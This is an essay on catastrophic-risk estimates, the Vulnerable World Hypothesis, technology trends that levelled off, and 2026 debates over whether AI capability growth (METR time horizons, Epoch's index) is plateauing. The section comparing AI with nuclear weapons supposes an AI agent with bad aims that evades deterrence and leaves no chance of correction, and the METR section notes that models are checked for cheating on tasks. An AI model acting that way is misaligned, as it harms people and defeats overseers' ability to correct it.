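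Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If we start from the first members of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the probable limit drops to 1 in 870,000. Other evidence fits these limits. *Homo erectus*, for example, lasted more than 1.7 million years.

They also tested whether survivorship could have distorted their results. In their simplest model, it changed the limits by less than a factor of two, even if intelligent observers usually take extremely long to appear. The effect could be larger if observers always needed nearly the full 200,000 years to appear, but they found that implausible. Thomas thinks no correction was needed at all.

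None of these limits applies to nuclear weapons or AI, because the method assumes that a danger has stayed the same or shrunk over the whole period. Our ancestors lived with asteroids and volcanoes for 200,000 years, but with nuclear weapons for only the last 81. If we demand the same one-in-a-million level of confidence, 81 years of survival show only that the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear weapons is below about 1 in 6. (Few people think it is anywhere near that high, but they have other reasons for this.)

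Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that man-made risks are much greater than natural ones. They suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. Kennedy's odds would then imply an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000 in 1962, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. Technology can also make natural dangers worse. A small asteroid that would once have done only local damage could now start a war if a government mistook it for an attack.

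### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a large urn, with no way to put one back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is an invention that destroys the civilisation that draws it, either inevitably or unless people take extraordinary measures. So far we have drawn many white balls, some grey ones and no black one. Bostrom thinks this is due to luck rather than wise policy.

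Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without hinting at the secret, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Most people would never destroy a city, but a few would do it out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened.

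This would be an extreme version of Nielsen's "recipes for ruin", but Bostrom describes other kinds of black ball. A new weapon might give a huge advantage to whichever country struck first. A profitable product might do a little damage each time someone used it, until the total became disastrous, as in a much worse version of global warming. Or an experiment might have a deadly side effect that nobody had noticed.

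Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as one that kills 15% of the world's people or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Governments cannot reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their security is at stake. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

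In his most controversial suggestion for protecting such a world, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI systems check the recordings for signs that someone is preparing mass destruction. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Some readers took this as a call for mass surveillance. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that Bostrom calls it necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous invention exists. That is a fair defence, and his paper also acknowledges that such a system could have bad consequences.

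One disadvantage of using totalitarian rule to prevent a catastrophe is that it could create the people it is supposed to stop. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that such rule can make its victims and supporters want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The novel illustrates the effect but can't show how often it happens.

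Ćirković also objects that luck is very hard to prove, and that an urn is a crude model of invention because new technologies grow out of older ones through years of design and testing. He proposes that researchers map the technologies that might be possible, find the dangerous ones in advance and leave them alone. Bostrom partly agrees. He suggests giving the balls different textures as clues to their colour, and he wants people to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. But Castle Bravo shows that experts can be badly wrong even about a device they have already built, and von Neumann would have doubted that anyone could separate the dangerous techniques from the useful ones.

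Another weakness is that the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute. According to the hypothesis, a black ball will appear at some level of technology, so each harmless invention only shows that we have not reached that level yet. We can still infer from past inventions that black balls are not very common. But if one ball in 1,000 were black, we would have an 82% chance of drawing 200 balls without finding one, and an 86% chance of finding at least one in the next 2,000. Nobody knows the real proportion, or whether it stays the same as technology becomes more powerful.

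### AI compared with nuclear weapons

Useful and harmful abilities are hard to separate in AI, and this was the feature of technology that worried von Neumann most. A system that finds flaws in software can help a bank fix them or a thief exploit them. AI developers also face some of the same pressure to race as the scientists who built the atomic bomb. Many of those scientists joined the American project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and they kept working after Germany was defeated.

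The record for AI is much shorter, at about four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the 95% standard, four years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly rates above about 53%. Most people believe the risk is low, and they have to rely mainly on other evidence for that.

AI also has far more commercial value than a bomb. A government can give up some of its warheads without making its citizens poorer, but giving up AI would mean losing products that people use every day. This makes a ban harder to agree on and to keep. But customers also give companies a reason to make AI safe, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. That reason is weaker when the harm falls on strangers, as it did with leaded petrol.

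Many more people can obtain AI than nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, largely because the materials are so difficult to make. Training the most advanced AI systems also takes scarce equipment and a lot of money, but copying a trained system is cheap. Krishnan notes that companies had already released models above the size that some policymakers considered dangerous, including some that anyone could download, and that the feared disasters had not followed. He wrote this in 2025, when systems were less capable than in 2026. Nobody can recall a downloaded model if someone later finds a dangerous use for it.

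A nuclear weapon also does nothing until a person decides to use it, and so far the people in charge have wanted to stay alive. Nuclear deterrence depends on that wish, because it works by threatening an attacker with destruction. An AI agent can take many steps without a person approving each one. If it had bad aims and could survive a counterattack, or did not care whether it survived, deterrence might not stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a system might also leave no chance to correct the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that developers can limit what an agent is able to do, but the nuclear record offers little evidence about how well that would work, because warheads do not act on their own.

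## Technologies that stopped improving: aircraft speed, processor clock speed and early AI

Many technologies have stopped improving without any disaster. In 1965, the aircraft speed record had been rising for sixty years, and the rise was still accelerating. Processor clock speeds showed a similar pattern in 2000. Both levelled off within a few years. AI research itself has stalled twice, though the collapse was mainly in funding.

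### Aircraft speed

The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 had a ground speed of about 11 km/h, into a gusty wind. By April 1939, the German pilot Fritz Wendel had reached 755 km/h in a propeller plane. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, so propeller planes could not get much faster. Wendel's record for piston engines lasted until 1969, though jets passed it in 1945. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the official record rose by an average of 26 km/h a year until a British research jet beat it by a wide margin in 1956, and by 208 km/h a year from then until 1965.

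The SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, set the current speed record of 3,530 km/h in July 1976, only 6% faster than a closely related plane had flown in 1965. If the record had kept rising at its pace from 1956 to 1965, it would have reached about 16,000 km/h by 2026.

Heat was the main physical obstacle. NASA's *SR-71 Blackbird* reports that the plane reached temperatures above 600°F (about 315°C) on long flights at three times the speed of sound, so Lockheed built it mostly from titanium. The engines worked partly as ramjets, which use the plane's speed to compress the air. The airframe could have gone faster, according to The National Interest's *Mach 3 SR-71 “Blackbird” Was Decades Ahead of Its Time*, but the engine maker would not guarantee its engines above 800°F.

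In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander suggests that ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h and that nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. But an uncrewed ramjet test vehicle had reached about 4,600 km/h in the 1950s, so this was the limit of a particular engine rather than of ramjets in general. The X-15, a crewed rocket plane, flew at 6.7 times the speed of sound in October 1967, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Real X-Jet*. It does not hold the jet record because it used a rocket and took off attached to a bomber. Physics made extreme speed difficult and expensive, but Alexander is right that too few people wanted to pay for it. Satellites could take many of the SR-71's photographs, and the Air Force retired the plane in 1990, though Congress later paid for a brief return.

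Airliners stopped getting faster even sooner, and at a much lower speed. The Boeing 707 of the 1960s cruised at 525 knots (972 km/h), while the airliners of 2009 cruised at 480 to 510 knots, according to the MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*. Mark Drela, an MIT professor of aeronautics, says the main reason is fuel economy. Newer engines save fuel by pushing a large amount of air backwards fairly slowly, instead of a small amount very fast, but they work best at slightly lower speeds.

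### Concorde and the ban on sonic booms

The exception was Concorde, an airliner that Britain and France agreed to build in 1962. It flew at just over twice the speed of sound and once crossed from New York to London in under three hours. Airlines took out options on more than 70, but only British Airways and Air France flew it. The plane carried just 100 passengers and burned a lot of fuel, and a return ticket across the Atlantic cost more than £6,000, according to CBS News' *Au Revoir, Concorde*.

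A Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000 and killed 113 people. Flights resumed in November 2001, but by 2003 the manufacturer expected maintenance over the next few years to cost £40 million more than the airlines had planned for. FlightGlobal reported that a new cockpit security door cost $300,000 on Concorde, because the fleet was so small and unusual, but could cost as little as $25,000 on a Boeing. Air France had been filling only about half its Concorde seats, and it filled only a fifth once the Iraq war began. Air France and British Airways both retired Concorde in 2003. Air France said the plane had made a profit until the crash, but governments had paid to develop it.

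Concorde also had few places to fly. A plane moving faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land, because researchers could not say how loud a boom the public should have to accept. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposal published in June, would replace the ban with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the boom's pressure at ground level. Concorde's boom was nearly twenty times stronger. A plane could meet the limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound, so that the warmer air below bends the shock waves back upwards before they reach the ground. Congress and the White House had pressed the FAA for the change, according to *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (Daleo, 2026).

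The ban does not explain most of the levelling off. It never applied to military aircraft, and the speed record had barely changed in the eight years before the ban began. Congress had already stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. Concorde could legally fly from London and Paris to New York, probably its best market, but airlines still struggled to fill its seats. But the ban may have prevented a cheaper successor by closing off routes such as New York to Los Angeles. If the FAA adopts its proposal, airlines may find out how many passengers would pay for supersonic flights on those routes.

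Meanwhile, flying improved in ways that mattered to more people. British Airways carried about 2.5 million passengers on Concorde in 27 years. The airline industry expected to carry five billion in 2025, or 2.5 million about every four and a half hours, at an average fare 44% lower in real terms than in 2014 (Skift, *Global Aviation Set for Record $1 Trillion Revenue in 2025*, 2024). *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft* (Hameed and Rutherford, 2025) found that the average new jet burned 43% less fuel per tonne-kilometre in 2024 than in 1970. That improvement has stalled since 2020. Manufacturers have been putting new engines on old designs, which saves less fuel than designing a new plane.

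### Processor clock speed

A processor works in steps timed by an internal clock, and its clock speed is the number of ticks per second. Intel's 386 processor ran at 16 million ticks per second (16 MHz) in 1985. By the end of 2004, the company's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz), so clock speeds had doubled about every two and a half years. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6 GHz, when the earlier trend would have taken them past 1,000 GHz.

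The earlier gains depended on a pattern called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues at IBM in 1974. A processor is made of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. The power that each one uses when it switches is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance is the amount of electric charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt. Suppose engineers make a transistor 30% smaller in every dimension. Its capacitance falls by about 30%. They can also lower the voltage by 30%, because the electric field inside a thinner switch stays just as strong. The smaller transistor can switch about 40% faster, yet it uses only half as much power. It also takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip, and the chip as a whole gives off the same amount of heat as before. Chipmakers could repeat this every few years and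 get more transistors and a faster clock each time.

Leakage current limited how far engineers could lower the voltage. A transistor that switches at a lower voltage leaks more current when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as the switching voltage falls. Dennard's paper had already noted that this behaviour does not scale. The leakage hardly mattered while voltages were high, but by about 2005 it was so large that engineers could not lower the voltage much below one volt. The table shows how shrinking transistors by 30% affects a chip, with and without a matching fall in voltage.

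| Each quantity as a multiple of its old value | Voltage falls, clock speeds up | Voltage stays the same, clock speeds up | Voltage and clock stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Transistors in the same area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Heat from the same area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

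Once the voltage stopped falling, each faster generation would have given off twice as much heat from the same area. Even at a constant clock speed, the heat rose by 40% with each generation, so designers began to leave parts of a chip switched off while others worked. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz version of the Pentium 4. Enthusiasts have since passed 9 GHz by cooling their processors with liquid helium, but this is impractical for ordinary computers.

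Computing continued to improve because transistors kept shrinking. Chipmakers used the additional transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip, and ordinary desktop computers had two cores by 2005. They also designed processors to do more work per clock cycle, so Intel's Core 2 processors of 2006 were faster at most tasks than the Pentium 4 despite their slower clocks.

This made programmers' work harder. A faster clock speeds up every program, but additional cores help only if the program can do several things at once. If a tenth of a program's work has to happen in sequence, 100 cores make it about nine times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Training a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, divides up unusually well because it consists largely of multiplications that can happen at the same time. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip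 of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, over a thousand times as many as the Pentium 4, but its clock runs at about half the speed.

### The AI winters

AI researchers call the periods when their funding collapsed "AI winters". Early researchers had made bold promises. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English, and some of those involved expected to solve translation within five years. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

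The early programs worked well on small problems but failed on larger ones. Many searched through possible sequences of steps. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps, which even an early computer could check, but 100 billion billion sequences of twenty steps. Translation was difficult for a different reason. Programs with a dictionary and some grammar lacked the knowledge of the world needed to determine which meaning of a word made sense.

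Governments cut funding for early AI when its results disappointed them. In 1966 an American committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and officials cut most of its funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British Science Research Council that no part of AI had produced "the major impact that was then promised". The British government then stopped supporting AI research at most universities. In 1974 the Pentagon's research agency cancelled a $3 million-a-year speech-recognition programme at Carnegie Mellon University because the system understood only sentences with a restricted grammar.

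Funding for AI returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from interviews with specialists. One checked customers' orders for the computer manufacturer DEC and saved it tens of millions of dollars. Japan began a ten-year project to build computers that could hold conversations and interpret pictures. The United States responded with a programme that eventually cost $1 billion, and Britain with a £350 million programme.

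At a conference in 1984, two leading researchers, Roger Schank and John McDermott, warned businesses that enthusiasm was out of control and disappointment would follow. Three years later the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI programs, collapsed because ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Expert systems were costly to update and made absurd mistakes on cases their rules did not cover. The Pentagon's research agency cut its AI spending sharply from 1987, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without meeting its most ambitious goals.

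The first winter lasted about six years. The second is harder to date, because researchers kept making progress after funding fell. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years later than Simon and Newell had predicted, and banks were using neural networks to read cheques. But some computer scientists still avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in the 2000s for fear of sounding like dreamers. Measured by large-scale investment, recovery took about 25 years, since that investment returned only after a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

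### From one S-curve to the next

Jets replaced propeller planes, and multi-core chips replaced faster clocks, much as Kurzweil's theory of successive S-curves would predict. But no engine replaced the SR-71's, although engineers knew of faster ones. Neural networks replaced hand-written rules only after a long delay. Researchers had been working on them since the 1950s, but in 1987 nobody had enough data or computing power to make them work well. Progress therefore continues only if a successor exists and somebody is willing to pay for it until it is better than what it replaces.

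Whether progress seems to stop suddenly also depends on what we measure. Clock speed levelled off within about two years, but the amount of computing $1,000 could buy kept rising. Aircraft speed levelled off in the 1960s, while flying got cheaper for decades. Travellers who wanted to cross the Atlantic in three hours were worse off after Concorde retired in 2003, but hardly anyone else lost anything they relied on, and engineers still know how to build supersonic planes.

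Alexander argues that the best way to predict when a trend will flatten is to understand what produces it, and that a clever engineer and a clever economist could have predicted when aircraft speed would. Some insiders saw these limits coming. Schank and McDermott warned about AI funding, and Dennard's paper identified the leakage thirty years before it became decisive. But people can know why a trend must end without knowing when it will. Intel was planning a 4 GHz processor until shortly before it gave up, and two governments spent a fortune on Concorde.

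### Which of these causes could stop AI?

AI could run into a physical limit, as processors did, because training the largest systems takes enormous amounts of electricity and many chips. The history of processors suggests that such a limit might stop one method of improvement and push developers towards others. Cost could limit progress more broadly, because most customers might prefer a cheaper system to a more intelligent one, just as airlines chose cheaper flights over faster ones. But demand for intelligence may be harder to satisfy than demand for speed, because a more capable AI can do work that the previous one could not do at all, while Concorde only saved passengers a few hours.

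Governments could also deliberately halt AI progress to protect bystanders, just as the FAA banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. The supersonic ban shows that such a rule can last for more than fifty years when few people have much to gain from lifting it. AI has far more users, so a similar ban would face much stronger opposition.

Another AI winter is also possible. The earlier ones began when a few government agencies lost confidence. Companies now provide most of the money and can earn some of it back from customers, so AI depends less on promises than it did in 1973. However, investors who have paid for growth in advance can lose confidence as quickly as officials, and they have much more money to withdraw.

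Some people think recursive self-improvement would let AI escape these limits, because AI, unlike an aeroplane, could design better versions of itself. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades. This did not keep Dennard scaling going, but it did help engineers find other ways to use the transistors. AI that did most of its own research might find ways around a limit much faster than people could, but it would still need electricity, factories and funding.

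None of these cases resembles the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Some companies failed and some researchers lost their jobs, but people kept nearly all the benefits. The cases are good evidence that a capability trend can end harmlessly, but they give little evidence of how likely AI's is to do so, because they were chosen for having levelled off. The level a trend reaches before it flattens also matters. The Soviet Union tested the most powerful bomb in history in October 1961, with a force of about 50 million tons of TNT. Bombs stopped getting larger mainly because armies had no use for larger ones, but by then they were already large enough to destroy any city on Earth.

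## A 2026 forecast that AI progress had already begun to level off

In February 2026, Ge and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argued that AI might already have passed a turning point like the one aircraft speed reached in the 1960s. They fitted a sigmoid to the best-known measurements of AI capability and dated the turning point to June 2025. Within weeks, METR had tested a new model that scored far above their curve. The forecast failed, but some of the reasons for its failure also count against confident forecasts that the growth will continue.

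### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary test scores stop at 100%, so they can't show whether ability is growing exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) therefore introduced the time horizon, which is based on task length and so has no maximum.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI model then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for any in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

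chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the chance of success is one half. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and an AI usually finishes much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the odds vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so their times are closer to those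 of a new employee or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project well.

The seven-month doubling time that METR found on its original tasks means more than threefold growth a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. It gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year, and 89 days for models released since 2024. Some of this apparent speed-up comes from the change of tasks, because the old set gave 165 days for models since 2023.

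### The sigmoid

Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's original time-horizon estimates for 15 models that were among the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their sigmoid was typically off by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. They put the sigmoid's turning point, where it reaches half its final height, at 6 June 2025. The best models then had time horizons of just over an hour and a half, so the curve would have levelled off at between three and four hours.

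Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison was not fair. They judged each curve on the data they had fitted it to, which favours the sigmoid because it has an extra adjustable number. The two curves were also fitted differently. METR minimised proportional errors, so mistaking two seconds for four counted as much as mistaking two hours for four, while Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes. GPT-2 could manage only tasks of a few seconds, so it had almost no influence on their sigmoid, and a handful of models from 2025 determined the curve's shape.

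METR had considered a sigmoid but rejected it because it saw no sign of slowing and because a sigmoid's ceiling is very hard to estimate from the rising part alone. That difficulty is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but the ceiling could still be low.

The paper also offers an explanation of why growth might look exponential and then stop. Ge and colleagues divide a model's ability into two parts. Base ability comes mostly from training on enormous amounts of text. Reasoning comes from further training in which the model learns to work through a problem in writing before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 models began to do in September 2024. The two parts multiply each other:

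time horizon = *c*₁ × base ability × (1 + *c*₂ × reasoning)

Each part follows its own sigmoid, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants fitted to the data. They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just as reasoning was starting to improve rapidly, and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

This can look like exponential growth. Suppose, for example, that an AI system has three components, each multiplying its ability by ten and then leveling off. If each takes off as the previous one flattens, ability goes from 1 to 10, then 100, then 1,000. If there is no fourth component, it stays at about 1,000. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their account resembles Kurzweil's theory of successive S-curves, except that they do not assume another curve will always arrive in time.

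They called continued exponential growth plausible too, and said their aim was to show how fragile the existing forecasts were.

### What later models scored

There was already evidence against the sigmoid before the paper came out. In December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its measurements, with an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the paper's data stop a month earlier. This result was not decisive on its own, because METR's revised estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes had a margin of error from just under three hours to about twelve, so the true figure could still have been below the sigmoid's ceiling.

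Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the date printed on the paper. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that range is above the level where the sigmoid flattened out. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought that forecast was also much too low.

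In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results in November, using some tasks that would take people far longer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the exponential trend had continued. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is more than ten times the sigmoid's ceiling.

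There has been less time to test the two-part model, because it forecast roughly the same growth as METR's exponential until July 2026 and a plateau only after that. There was no sign of the plateau by November. Ge and colleagues expected it only if developers made no new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, so a defender of the model could reply that they must have made one, but the same reply would be available however long the growth went on.

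### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into a single scale and does not depend on timing people. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

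Epoch fitted that trend to data from 1 September 2026, when the index seemed to be stalling. No model had beaten the 162 points Claude Fable 5 scored on 9 June. The trend line had reached 165, and the record was close to the bottom of the range Epoch would have predicted for a new leading model. The pause had also begun within days of when Ge and colleagues expected reasoning to pass its turning point. An observer that August could reasonably have thought the forecast was right after all.

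But by November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). A summer without a new record was little evidence that progress had leveled off, because companies release their best models a few times a year, at uneven intervals.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had earlier compared several curves more strictly than Ge and colleagues did. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures of capability, including METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating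 curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

Ge and colleagues therefore agree with Epoch that reasoning models caused the recent surge, but they disagree about whether it will last. Epoch's comparison can't settle this because none of its eight curves was a sigmoid.

### Plateaus that forecasters announced too early

Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in May 2026, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, with a mock hall of fame for people who wrongly thought a trend was levelling off. He put the United Nations third. Its demographers have repeatedly forecast that birth rates in countries where they were falling would soon fall more slowly, but the rates have kept falling at the same pace.

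Among mistaken forecasts of a plateau, the sigmoid paper ranks first, and the solar power forecasts in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* rank second. The agency kept expecting new solar installations to level off or even fall, while actual installations kept growing. In 2009, for example, it expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar power by 2030, and the world passed that figure in 2016.

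Alexander chose these three examples because the forecasters were wrong. Someone else could collect examples of the opposite mistake, such as von Foerster's prediction of an infinite population and Intel's plans for a 4 GHz Pentium. To find out which mistake is more common, we would need a list of trends chosen without regard to how they turned out.

### Lindy's law

Alexander recommends Lindy's law to people who don't know what produces a trend. In his example, a walker who knows nothing about geysers passes one with a sign saying it last erupted ten minutes ago. An eruption in the next hour seems quite likely. If the sign said 100,000 years ago, an eruption that soon would seem very unlikely, because the walker would have to have arrived in the last hour of a 100,000-year gap.

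The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose a trend has lasted *T* years and we are looking at it at a random point in its life, so that the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It will last another *t* years only if that share is no more than *T*/(*T* + *t*). Therefore

chance of lasting *t* more years = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

This is almost identical to Laplace's formula for the turkey's meals. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. It therefore has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner.

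That figure depends heavily on the starting date, and people can reasonably choose different ones.

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of lasting 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 50% | 17% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 3 | 40% | 23% |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 41% |
| A neural network's win in an image-recognition contest, 2012 | 14 | 12.5% | 58% |

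In this formula, seven more years is the median, although Alexander writes that the trend should continue that long "on average". The trend is as likely to end before then as after. The mean is infinite, because a few trends would last so long that they dominate the average. If we stopped counting after 100 more years, the mean would be about 19 years, and if we stopped after 1,000, it would be about 35. Squaring *T*/(*T* + *t*) would make the mean equal to the time elapsed, but it would also raise the chance of an end within two years from 22% to 40%.

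The assumption that the question is asked at a random moment is also doubtful. People argue about whether AI is levelling off when something has drawn their attention to it, such as a disappointing or surprising model. The rule would also have done badly for aircraft speed. In 1965, after about sixty years of rising speeds, it would have given only a 3% chance that the rise would end within two years.

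An "end" here means any change in the shape of the trend, including a speed-up. METR's seven-month doubling time arguably ended in 2023 or 2024, when growth became faster. So the chance that AI levels off within two years would be lower than the 22% chance of an end.

Alexander uses the rule to shift the burden of proof onto people who are sure that AI will never reach some frightening level. He says they should either explain how AI progress works and why it will stop, or accept the rule's answer. This is fair, but anyone confident that the trend will continue all the way to superintelligence also needs a better argument than how long it has lasted so far. If we count from 2019, the rule gives the trend less than an even chance of lasting another ten years.

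### The choice of scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that we can't say whether AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall" without a scale on which every step is the same amount of improvement. AI capability has no such scale, unlike temperature, where one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter. METR's chart, which measures capability in hours, shows exponential growth, while Epoch's index has risen in a straight line since 2024, even though both cover mostly the same models.

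The claim that AI had passed a turning point depends partly on the scale. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted grows fastest in June 2025 on a linear scale of minutes. On a logarithmic scale, which METR uses to show its trend as a straight line, the same curve has no turning point, because its slope falls from the beginning. Its ceiling is the same on either scale.

A tenfold increase in time horizon may also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. A tenfold improvement from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models improved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may have occurred because tasks in that range differ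 little in difficulty.

### Too few long tasks

METR's measurements are least certain for the newest models, which matter most for detecting a plateau. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Researchers call a test saturated when a model can do nearly everything in it. A saturated test can't distinguish a model slightly better than the test requires from one that is far better, which is why the range for Opus 4.6 was so wide. On a test with a maximum score, saturation looks like a plateau even if the models are still improving.

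Errors in the human task times affect the level of the trend more than its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for failed human attempts and estimated task lengths. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve them. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the slope.

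### Tests and real work

More seriously, progress on these tasks may not resemble progress at work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by trial and error, with automatic rewards for correct answers, and this has produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Epoch notes that the acceleration it found is concentrated in these two subjects. Its fourth measure, which gives a model five attempts at a programming problem without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

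In METR's November update, the models did worse than people on the tasks that call for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

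*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the charts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. The measure is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the same models, the length implied by test scores was 33 times the length OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times the length Google found. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts would predict.

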